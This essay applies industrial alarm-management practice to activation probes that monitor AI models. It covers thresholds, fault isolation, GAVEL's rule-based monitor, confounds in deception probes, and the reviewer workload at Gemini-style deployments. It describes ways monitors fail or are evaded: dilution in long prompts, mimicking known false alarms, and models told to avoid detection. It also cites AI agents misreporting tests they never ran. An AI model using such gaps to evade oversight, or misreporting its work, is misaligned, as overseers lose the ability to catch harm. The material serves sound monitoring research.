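One option is to train the detector for the part of the score range that matters. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained for good ranking only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. When Gao trained a version for the 5% threshold, recall fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, so the experiment mainly shows that a detector with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm.

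**Thresholds can fail when the calibration data differ from the test data.** On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with the main activation monitor (14 of 75 harmless cases) and 20.0% with both the combined monitor and the one that used only visible information. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a result as bad as the activation monitor's would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The monitor without activations did no better, so the excess was probably caused by the change in tasks between the two sets and not by anything peculiar to activations. A larger calibration set of the same kind would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely. The developer needs harmless cases that match current use, which are hard to get when the baseline keeps changing.

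The overall false-alarm rate can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one type of task. At the 5% threshold, the AgentDojo monitor without activations raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and under 3% overall.

The results also depend on what counts as a case. At the 5% threshold, the same monitor caught 36% of the positive cases when each case was one attempt, and 5% when each case was ten attempts. More attempts give harmless behavior more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. A developer therefore has to decide before calibrating whether an alarm applies to one attempt or to the whole task.

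The audit is small. The two agent settings use one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covers only one kind of attack, and its 38 positive cases fell short of Gao's minimum of 40. ST-WebAgentBench was one harmless test case short. For high-stakes conversations and refusals, Gao already knew earlier results on the same data. About a fifth of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, though the results were similar on the remaining 762. Gao did not test attackers who try to evade the monitor, or measure how false alarms affect reviewers and users.

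The settings are not a random sample either, so we cannot use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general, and Gao does not argue that they usually fail. Each setting has a single monitor with a false-alarm budget of 5% or 10%. Each probe in the 1,000-probe bank would have a budget of 0.001%, and certifying its threshold would take 3,000 times as many harmless cases as Gao had for AgentDojo.

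## Working out which fault caused the alarms

Even with well-chosen thresholds, a single fault in a chemical plant can set off many alarms, most of them for equipment that is working properly. Engineers design residuals so that each fault triggers a different combination of them, and they trace disturbances back through a map of the plant. Probes on an AI model can also raise alarms together, because related behaviors may look alike in the activations. The closest counterpart to the industrial method is GAVEL, a system from January 2026 that detects simple elements of behavior and uses written rules to combine them. These rules leave some of the same ambiguities as the combinations of residuals. A probe may also respond to a topic or instruction that happens to accompany the behavior.

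### How one fault triggers many alarms

Suppose the reading from a tank's level sensor slowly drifts above the true level. The controller responds by opening the outlet valve. More liquid flows into the next tank, where another controller opens its own valve, and a heater further along needs more power to warm the larger flow. Only one instrument is faulty, but alarms may sound for two flows, two valves and a heater. The faulty sensor may raise no alarm, because its controller keeps the reading on target.

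### Fault signatures

Engineers can limit this spread by choosing what each residual depends on. Each of the tank's three checks, for example, ignored one source of information. In the terms of *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), a residual is sensitive to a fault that makes it nonzero, and a fault is decoupled from a residual that does not react to it. A fault signature matrix records which is which:

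| Residual | A: flow meters | B: level sensor | C: pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ignores the level sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: ignores the pressure gauge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: ignores the flow meters | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a fault's signature, which engineers match against the pattern of alarms. A is 110, B is 011 and C is 101.

Any two of faults A, B and C, or all three at once, trigger all three residuals, giving 111. An engineer who sees 111 knows that there is more than one fault, but not which ones. Two faults can also cancel out in a residual they share, as B and C did when both instruments stuck at the same value and produced A's signature.

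A leak (fault D) also gives the pattern 110. The level sensor and the gauge still agree, but both show less liquid than the flow meters imply. The engineer therefore cannot tell a leak from a faulty flow meter by the pattern of alarms alone. The sign of the residuals helps a little, because a leak always makes the level lower than expected, while a flow meter can be wrong in either direction. To be sure, the engineer needs another measurement, such as one from a liquid detector under the tank.

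A real matrix can have the same problem. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) covers 11 faults in a turbocharged petrol engine. With the original seven residuals, one fault triggers none of them, and three pairs of faults have identical signatures. Five extra residuals make the hidden fault detectable and separate two of the pairs. The faults in the third pair still can't be told apart, because each triggers all 12 residuals.

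Faults that affect every residual are also hard to rule out. A weak one may push only some residuals past their thresholds, so it could explain almost any set of alarms. Engineers therefore also keep an isolability matrix. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses one to show which other faults remain possible diagnoses for each true fault.

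The matrix is easiest to interpret when each fault has its own observer, which gives three faults the signatures 100, 010 and 001. Every combination of faults then has a unique pattern, a property that *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls strong isolability. However, this matrix covers fewer faults. Three residuals can form seven patterns other than 000, which engineers can assign either to seven single faults or to three faults and all their combinations. Cancelling the effects of all the other faults from each residual also uses up scarce redundant measurements.

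### Contribution plots and smearing

A signature matrix needs residuals built around known faults. Without them, engineers who get an alarm from PCA's squared prediction error, Q, often turn to a contribution plot, which divides Q among the sensors. The contribution of sensor i is

cᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the reading and x̂ᵢ is the value that PCA reconstructs. The sensor with the largest contribution becomes the main suspect.

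The sensor that contributes most to Q may not be the faulty one. Suppose three branch pipes, A, B and C, feed a main pipe, and each of the four pipes has a flow meter. The branch flows vary independently and by equal amounts. PCA keeps three directions, and the remaining direction corresponds to the rule that the branch flows add up to the main flow. If the meter on branch A reads six standard deviations too high while the other readings are exactly average, Q is 6. The healthy main meter contributes 3 of this, while the faulty meter contributes only 1.

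Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, trace this "smearing" to the way PCA reconstructs every reading from the same few scores, so an error in one sensor changes the expected values of the others. Smearing also depends on how many directions the engineers keep, and it tends to be worse between sensors that normally move together.

In 2008 Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a remedy. For each sensor, they asked how far Q would fall if that one reading could take whatever value fitted the others best. The answer is the reconstruction-based contribution:

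RBCᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ÷ c̃ᵢᵢ

Here c̃ᵢᵢ is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights of sensor i in the retained directions. If a single sensor is faulty and the normal variation is negligible, no other sensor can have a larger RBC than the faulty one, because correcting the faulty reading reduces Q to zero, its minimum.

Other sensors can do equally well, though. The table gives both measures for the branch A fault, first with one meter on the main pipe and then with two:

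| Meter | Contribution, one main meter | RBC, one main meter | Contribution, two main meters | RBC, two main meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pipe (each) | 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Branch A (faulty) | 1 | 6 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Branch B | 1 | 6 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Branch C | 1 | 6 | 1.8 | 8 |

With only one meter on the main pipe, all four meters are equally suspect, which is correct because one equation is not enough to identify which of its terms is wrong. Adding a second meter on the main pipe nearly rules out a fault in the main-pipe meters, but the branch meters remain equally suspect. A second meter on branch A would break that tie.

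This guarantee does not hold for small faults, because normal variation can hide them. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of various sizes, each in one of six sensors. Among the faults that Q detected, the ordinary plot for Q ranked the right sensor first 78% of the time, and the reconstruction-based version did so 91% of the time.

The guarantee also fails when two sensors break at once. In simulations by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, ordinary contributions to Q then identified the faulty sensors in at most 7% of cases. Picking the sensors furthest from their own normal values worked better than any kind of contribution plot. They recommend detecting faults with all the sensors together but isolating them one sensor at a time, unless the PCA directions have a clear physical meaning. Isolating faults one sensor at a time suits broken sensors better than disturbances that spread. In the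 two-tank example, the healthy flow meters' readings would be far from normal while the drifting level sensor's reading stayed exactly on target.

### Tracing a disturbance to its source

PCA finds which measurements move together, but not which one affects which. A causal map adds this with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For the two tanks, arrows run from the level sensor to the first valve, then to the flow, the second tank and the heater. An engineer marks the variables in alarm and follows the arrows backward, looking for one that could have disturbed them all. Control loops complicate the search because the path can return to the variable where the engineer started.

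Engineers can draw the map from piping diagrams and knowledge of the process. *Root-KGD* (2024), for example, combines a knowledge graph of the plant with reconstruction-based contributions. Engineers can also estimate the map from data, for instance with transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past improves the prediction of a second variable beyond what the second variable's own past provides. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019) uses this measure to draw the arrows, then ranks variables as possible sources. A variable ranks high if it strongly influences others that also rank high.

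The method helped with two faults at petrochemical plants. But significance tests and other steps meant to bring the map closer to the true causes did not improve the rankings, and may have made them worse. The rankings are therefore better treated as a list of places to look than as proof of a cause. *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) scores such lists by how many variables an engineer has to check to reach the true source, so a list with the source in tenth place scores 10.

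### Why probes raise alarms together

Few of these methods transfer directly to activations. A contribution plot could rank the activations at a layer, but a developer would learn very little from the top one, since behaviors are usually spread over many. *ABIGX* (2023) adds that reconstructing one variable at a time neglects the connections between variables, which could be a serious problem in nonlinear models such as neural networks. A signature matrix with a probe in place of each residual is more promising.

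A single request can set off probes for several related behaviors because the probes' weights point in similar directions. In a model with only two activations, the first might rise with any harmful request and the second might distinguish fraud from weapons. A fraud probe might then have weights (3, 1) and a weapons probe (3, −1). A fraudulent request with activations (2, 1) scores 7 on the fraud probe and 5 on the weapons probe, so both raise an alarm if the threshold is 4.

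*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the shared part from the rest. For each of 11 categories of harm, it subtracts the mean activations for 100 harmless prompts from those for 100 matching harmful ones. The same calculation on a mixture of all the categories gives a general harm vector g. The category residual is what remains of a category vector v after removing its component along g:

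r = v − (v·g ÷ g·g) g

In the small example, subtracting the general harm direction leaves (0, 1) for fraud and (0, −1) for weapons, and the fraudulent request scores 1 for fraud and −1 for weapons. The subtraction resembles decoupling a fault from a residual, but it removes only the general harm direction, so two category residuals can still overlap.

Probes can each be accurate on their own and still overlap. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy for 55 probes, one for each subcategory of harm. But each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ordinary requests, not from other kinds of harmful prompts, so a probe that had learned only to detect harm in general could do well on that test.

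Behaviors with similar names may also overlap less than expected. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that, in models fine-tuned to misbehave, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model's self-assessment. *Telling FIBS* cites evidence that different forms of deception may have different representations.

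A developer would therefore have to measure the overlaps. One way is to run every probe on examples of every behavior, using the thresholds intended for real use, and record how often each probe raises an alarm for each behavior. With 60 behaviors and a probe for each, the result would be a signature matrix of 3,600 entries, with percentages instead of zeros and ones. If two behaviors had nearly identical columns, the developer could not use the alarms to tell them apart, and would need to add another probe or treat them as one behavior. Combinations of behaviors would still need their own tests. This procedure is an inference from industrial practice.

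### GAVEL: combining simple elements with rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector to recognize 23 "cognitive elements" and combines these with logical rules, instead of training a detector for each kind of misuse. Seven elements are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as building trust, and six are ways of behaving, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, including taxation and payment tools. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organizations share rules for recognizing attacks.

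GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts expressing each element. The researchers then had the monitored model revise each text while thinking about the element, and saved its activations as it wrote. They used the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, in the middle and later layers. They trained a small neural network on these activations to give each element a separate probability, so it can detect several at the same token.

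In most of the tests, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. The nine rules then worked on this list of present elements. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with false alarms measured on harmless conversations about related subjects:

| Misuse | Rule | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creates content AND (tells user to click OR tells user to provide something OR personal information) | 95% | 0% |
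| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | Writes database query AND incorrect query syntax | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (emotional OR poses as human OR sycophantic) | 90% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creates content AND LGBTQ topic AND (threatens OR hate speech) | 100% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | Creates content AND electoral politics | 99% | 1% |
| Racism | Creates content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threatens OR hate speech) | 99% | 2% |
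| Tax-authority scam | Threatens AND taxation | 86% | 0% |
| Romance scam | Emotional AND (any instruction to user OR payment tools) AND (builds trust OR poses as human) | 100% | 1% |
| Online-shop scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction to user | 90% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 generated the test conversations, and GPT-5 checked them. Each of the nine kinds of misuse had 150 bad conversations, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 related harmless ones. GAVEL's mean AUROC was 0.99. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse reached 0.97, but it raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. These results support the case for elements, although the conversations were synthetic and the researchers wrote the rules for the same nine kinds of misuse.

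GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations, raising false alarms on 0.8% of one collection of everyday dialogues and 8.8% of UltraChat, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant. The results also vary between experiments. For the online-shop scam, the detector raised no false alarms in the main comparison, but the same kind of detector had a false-alarm rate of 14% in another test.

The examples were in English, but recall on four kinds of misuse was still 95% to 97% in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with false alarms on at most 2% of related harmless conversations. The elements and rules are plain text, so developers can reuse them on another model after collecting new activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues did this with four models. Monitoring added 0.21 milliseconds per token, an increase of less than 1%.

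The GAVEL paper also compares its method with GPT-4, a 2023 model, which read the conversations as text. The two performed about equally until harmless chatter was added around the misuse. GPT-4 then caught between 0% and 55% of cases, while GAVEL caught between 86% and 100%. When the misbehaving model was told to avoid detection, GAVEL usually did better, but on tax scams it caught 71% and GPT-4 caught 91%. A current model would be harder to beat. None of these tests included an attempt to produce misuse while keeping the elements out of the activations.

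### How GAVEL's rules compare with a signature matrix

GAVEL's elements correspond to residuals, and each rule describes the combination that identifies a fault. People can write these rules from a description of the misuse, whereas GateWatch's readable rules are found by software that searches labelled examples. A rule can also use OR to cover several signatures, such as a romance scammer asking for either a gift card or a bank transfer.

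A fault's signature also includes zeros, which mark the residuals it doesn't trigger, so the lack of an alarm from residual 3 is part of the evidence for a flow meter fault. GAVEL's rules can include NOT, but none of these nine do, so an extra element never rules anything out. For example, a romance scammer who asks for personal details and tells the victim to send money by a payment app also triggers the online-shop rule, and the reviewer cannot tell from the rules whether the two alarms mean two scams or one. Adding NOT would help only if the detector rarely missed elements, because a missed element looks the same as an absent one.

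In GAVEL, too, different situations can trigger the same alarm, as a leak and a faulty flow meter can. A genuine shop assistant may meet every condition of the online-shop scam rule by asking for an address, discussing a payment app and telling the customer to click a button. The false-alarm rate was low, probably because few of the harmless test conversations contained all these elements or because the detector missed some of them. To tell an honest shop from a fake one, a developer would need another element, such as a false claim about who is selling, or information from outside the conversation.

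Ignoring the order of events creates another ambiguity. Suppose a user asks about a tax deadline and, an hour later, asks for a threatening speech for a story's villain. Both elements of the tax-scam rule are now present, though they are unrelated. A shorter window would reduce such coincidences but could miss a scam that builds slowly.

### Telling a behavior from what accompanies it

Even perfect rules fail if the detectors respond to the wrong thing. Examples of deception often share a villainous character, an instruction to lie or a particular subject, and a probe can learn to detect any of these instead of deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on honest material that resembles deception, including sarcasm, requests for "wrong answers only", and a translator or actor repeating someone else's lie. The probes often raised false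 alarms.

A probe can respond to the instruction alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes that had learned to separate honest from deceptive instructions. The probes still separated the two when the model's inserted answers stated nothing that could be true or false, and they did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to identify what earlier probes were responding to. They had three models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In a second version, the true and false answers both followed the same character's prompt, so the prompt could not give the label away. Another test set true answers against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice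 was between "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is wrong but obedient.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
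| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the model is ordered to give the wrong answer, so obedience is no longer correlated with truth. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because the training addressed that problem, but the probe also did best with the characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

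Matched examples can expose such confusions during training. In the flattery study in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), 29% of the honest examples had the model agreeing with a user who was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get these wrong. A developer can investigate a single alarm in a similar way, by changing one detail and running the probe again. A plant engineer can do this with an accident only in a simulator. If a model's report claims that a test passed when it never ran, the developer can change the record so that the test did run and pass, while keeping the report the same. If the alarm persists, something other than the false claim must be causing it.

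Researchers can change the text to find out what triggers a probe, but they have to change the activations to show that a direction in them causes the behavior. Gupta and colleagues cite refusal as a good example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of several models, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed close to normal. Checking those abilities matters because a damaged model might also stop refusing.

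A direction in a model's activations may detect a behavior well but control it poorly. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions found by logistic regression with the difference between the mean activations of two classes. They tested each direction as a detector and by adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected better, but the difference in means changed the model's behavior more effectively. For flattery, the reverse was true. A probe that fails to control a behavior can therefore still be a useful alarm, but the alarm does not show what inside the model caused the behavior.

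## Keeping the number of alarms within what reviewers can handle

An operator may not have time to find the one fault behind a burst of alarms. If new alarms arrive every few seconds, nobody can compare them with a fault signature or follow a causal map backward. Plant engineers therefore limit how many alarms reach one person, and they have several ways to stay within that limit. Under the same limit, an AI service with a million conversations a day would need about 35 reviewers on duty around the clock for a single fairly good probe. A second automatic check could reduce that to less than one reviewer, but only if it makes different mistakes from the probe.

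### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down one unit, and staff shut down most of the others. One large unit, the catalytic cracker, kept running. About five hours after the disturbances began, there was an explosion at the refinery.

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident and reported its findings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel filled up, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas to a flame. The flare system could not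 handle that much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded after reaching a source of ignition 110 metres away.

According to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling*, the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures, because it made the operators' response less effective. The control room displays also gave no proper overview of the process, engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

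The wrong valve indication made the alarms harder to interpret. A better clue would have been that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The same comparison reveals the tank's stuck level sensor. A display comparing inflow with outflow might have helped the operators more than another alarm.

### What the standards count as too many alarms

Three documents guide most work on alarm systems. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide in 1999, and the current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed with a standard in 2009, now in its second edition as ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted that standard for international use, and the current version is IEC's *Management of alarm systems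 for the process industries* (2022).

ISA defines an alarm as a signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response, so a message that needs no response is not an alarm, even if it flashes and makes a noise. An alarm flood starts when an operator gets more than ten new alarms in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes.

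IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines targets from the ISA and IEC standards with some from EEMUA's previous edition:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | up to 20 | more than 20 |
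| Time spent in alarm floods | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | fewer than 5 | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | up to 5% | more than 5% |

The first row is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading turn around. Under the standards, the most an operator can manage over a long period is two alarms in ten minutes, or 12 an hour.

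A plant can stay within a limit on its average alarm rate and still have an alarm flood. Twelve alarms an hour is 288 a day, so a plant could meet that limit with 250 alarms in one ten-minute burst and 38 in the rest of the day. That burst would be about as intense as the one at Milford Haven. VanCamp reports in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems. This is why the standards also limit the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes and the time spent in floods.

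The numbers rest on less research than their wide use suggests. VanCamp, who sat on the ISA committee and worked for a company that sells alarm software, writes that they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Twelve alarms an hour is therefore best treated as a starting point. VanCamp advises plants to survey their own operators and study their own alarm floods before choosing targets, and he calls for more research on how operators perform.

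### Deciding which alarms to keep

Engineers start with rationalization, a review in which a team decides whether each alarm should exist. The team records the alarm's likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long they have to do it. If the operator has nothing to do, the team sends the signal to a log or a separate list of messages instead.

A full review of thousands of alarms takes months, so many plants begin with the few that sound most often. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre says existing plants may fix these sources first, but recommends a full review if the alarm rate stays too high or the alarm priorities are badly out of balance.

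Operators use priorities to decide which alarm to deal with first when several arrive together. Plants usually set an alarm's priority by combining the severity of the consequence with the time available to prevent it. The standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Plants often give far too many alarms high priority because the team imagines the worst possible chain of events, in which the operator's response fails, then the automatic protection, then the next human response. Almost any alarm looks critical on that basis, so VanCamp advises judging each one by its direct consequence.

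The same review would suit a bank of probes, although this is an inference from plant practice. An entry for a pump and one for an AI coding agent might look like this:

| | Pump: low outlet pressure | Coding agent: reports a test it never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Blocked inlet or worn pump | The test failed to start, or the agent skipped it |
| Consequence | A reactor loses its feed | Faulty code goes into use |
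| Action | Start the spare pump | Hold the change and run the test |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes | Until someone approves the change |

Many of the 60 dimensions in Anthropic's audit would be hard to fill in this way. For example, a reviewer can do little about an overly flattering answer after the user has read it. The developer could still log the scores and check the weekly average, which may show that a model update has made flattery more common. Only behaviors that someone can act on case by case need to trigger alarms for reviewers.

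### Deadbands and delay timers

Some useful alarms sound too often because a reading hovers around the threshold. Suppose the tank's high-level alarm sounds at 4.00 metres, and the level is measured every ten seconds. Ripples on the surface cause readings of 3.98, 4.01, 3.99, 4.02, 3.98, 4.01 and 3.97. The alarm sounds three times within a minute, which meets the most common criterion for a "chattering" alarm.

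A deadband sets a lower level for switching the alarm off than for switching it on. With a deadband of 5 centimetres, the alarm stays on until the reading drops below 3.95 metres, so it sounds once. An on-delay requires the reading to stay above the threshold for a set time before the alarm sounds. With a delay of 30 seconds, these ripples would not set off the alarm at all.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A 30-second delay matters little for a tank that fills by half a metre an hour, since the level rises less than half a centimetre in that time, but it may be too long for a reactor that overheats in a minute. Too wide a deadband can keep an alarm on long after the problem has gone, adding to the stale alarms on the operator's list.

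A probe that scores every token can chatter in the same way. Raising at most one alarm per conversation stops the repetition, much like a very wide deadband. Averaging the scores over several tokens acts more like an on-delay, because one odd token is no longer enough to raise an alarm. However, averaging can miss a harmful passage shorter than the averaging window.

### Suppression, grouping and matching floods

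An alarm can be useful in one state of the plant and meaningless in another. A pump that someone has switched off has a low outlet pressure, as it should. Suppression by plant state uses a rule such as

alarm = (outlet pressure is low) AND (pump is running)

so that the alarm works only when it means something. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time while, for example, a technician repairs the sensor. The time limit matters because people forget what they have hidden.

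Grouping combines alarms that come from one event. If a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may get separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low outlet pressure. The alarm system can show the pump failure and list the other two alarms under it. Grouping is simple when engineers know the sequence of alarms in advance, but less predictable cases need the root-cause methods described earlier.

Engineers can also compare an alarm flood with records of past ones. One simple measure divides the number of alarms that two floods share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the current flood has alarms for two flows, one valve and a heater. A past flood caused by a drifting level sensor had those four alarms plus one for a second valve, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A flood after a power cut had six alarms and shares only one with the current flood, so the similarity is 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11.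 The operator would therefore check the level sensor first. More elaborate methods also compare the order of the alarms, much as geneticists align DNA sequences. None of these methods helps much with a new combination of failures.

For an AI service, grouping is probably the most useful of the three. If a customer's software sends the same instructions with 5,000 different documents and the instructions trigger a probe, a reviewer needs to see only one case, with a count of 5,000. Matching could put new alarms next to similar ones that reviewers have already settled. An attacker could exploit this by making a harmful request resemble a known false alarm, so reviewers would still need to check a sample of the matched cases.

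### What the remedies achieved at one plant

Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, engineers at the chemical company Solvay, describe the results at a plant in Pasadena, Texas, that makes ingredients for detergents. The plant opened in 2015. Its alarm system showed three or four pages of active alarms at any time, and most alarms had the top priority because that was the default setting.

A team with operators from every shift reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. It met twice a month for at most five and a half hours each time, or about 66 hours in total. That allows at most about 26 seconds per alarm, so the team must have dealt with many similar alarms together. Alongside the review, the engineers separated alarms from routine messages and added rules such as the one for pumps that are switched off.

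| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm load | baseline | 84% lower |
| Alarms active at any time | three to four pages | 10 to 12 |
| Alarms with top priority | most | close to the recommended 5% |
| Alarm horn | disabled | working |

The project also lowered the plant's insurance premium. The account doesn't give the original alarm rate, but an 84% cut would bring a plant down to 12 alarms an hour only if it started at 75 or fewer. This is one success, reported by the people responsible for it. Much of the excess at their plant was easy to remove, so a plant that has already fixed its worst alarms should expect a smaller gain.

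### When suppression hides a real fault

The main danger of suppressing alarms is that it can hide real faults along with false ones, as happened at Pasadena. The plant had left its alarm horn off after start-up because of the flood of nuisance alarms. Operators then got no sound for any alarm, and sometimes didn't notice that important equipment had shut down until production stopped.

A narrow rule can fail too. The pump rule depends on a signal that reports whether the pump is running, and if that signal wrongly indicates "off", a running pump can lose pressure without an alarm. The same kind of error occurred at Milford Haven, where the screen showed a valve as open when it was shut. The rule also hides the low-pressure alarm when a pump stops by accident, which is safe only if the separate alarm for pump failure works.

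Plants reduce these risks by keeping records of what they suppress. IEC sets requirements for recording shelved alarms and separate rules for shelving the most important ones. It also covers monitoring for unauthorized suppression. VanCamp says managers should read the list of suppressed alarms alongside the list of stale ones, because suppressing a stale alarm improves the statistics without fixing the problem.

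Suppose an AI developer switches off its cyberattack probe for a company that tests network security. The false alarms from that customer stop, but anyone who steals one of its accounts can then use the model for cyberattacks without setting off the probe. It would be less risky to raise the probe's threshold for that customer until a set date and occasionally check the alarms this hides.

### How many reviewers one probe would need

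Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day and 10 of them are bad. A probe with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 7 of the 10 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 417 an hour. If each reviewer can check 12 an hour, the service needs about 35 reviewers on duty day and night. Keeping each of those posts filled takes a little over four people working 40 hours a week, so the total is nearly 150 people for one probe.

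The reviewers would also find the work discouraging, because only one alarm in 1,430 is real. A reviewer who checks 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift would see a real case about once in 15 shifts, and would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false.

A second automatic check changes this completely. Suppose a larger model reads every flagged conversation, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

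| | Bad conversations caught | False alarms | Alarms for reviewers | Posts at 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 7 | 10,000 | 10,007 | 35 |
| Probe and second check | 6.3 | 100 | 106 | 0.4 |

About one alarm in 17 is now real. Recall falls from 70% to 63% because this second check can only remove alarms, including some real ones.

The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, but they may not, because conversations that a probe misclassifies are often hard for any monitor to classify. Both could flag a lesson on how computer viruses spread as an attack. If the second check wrongly keeps 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers get about 1,000 a day and the service needs three or four posts. To measure the actual rate, a developer has to test the second check on conversations that the probe has already flagged, because a false-alarm rate measured on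 ordinary traffic would be misleading.

The limit of twelve alarms an hour also applies to plant operators, who see a short message about equipment they know, whereas an AI reviewer may have to read a long conversation. If each review took an hour, handling the alarms from the probe alone would require 417 reviewers on duty at all times, and even the 106 alarms left by the second check would require four or five.

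### Google DeepMind's probes for long inputs

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini that check users' input for cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, describes the tests behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because a request to find a weakness in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker.

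Long prompts caused the worst failures. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but the researchers trained most of their probes on short ones because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. For the tests, they hid harmful requests in whole codebases.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens will tend to miss a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0, ten harmful tokens score 5 each, and the threshold is 0.3. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is 0.00005, so it raises no alarm. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a very long prompt can dilute its average too.

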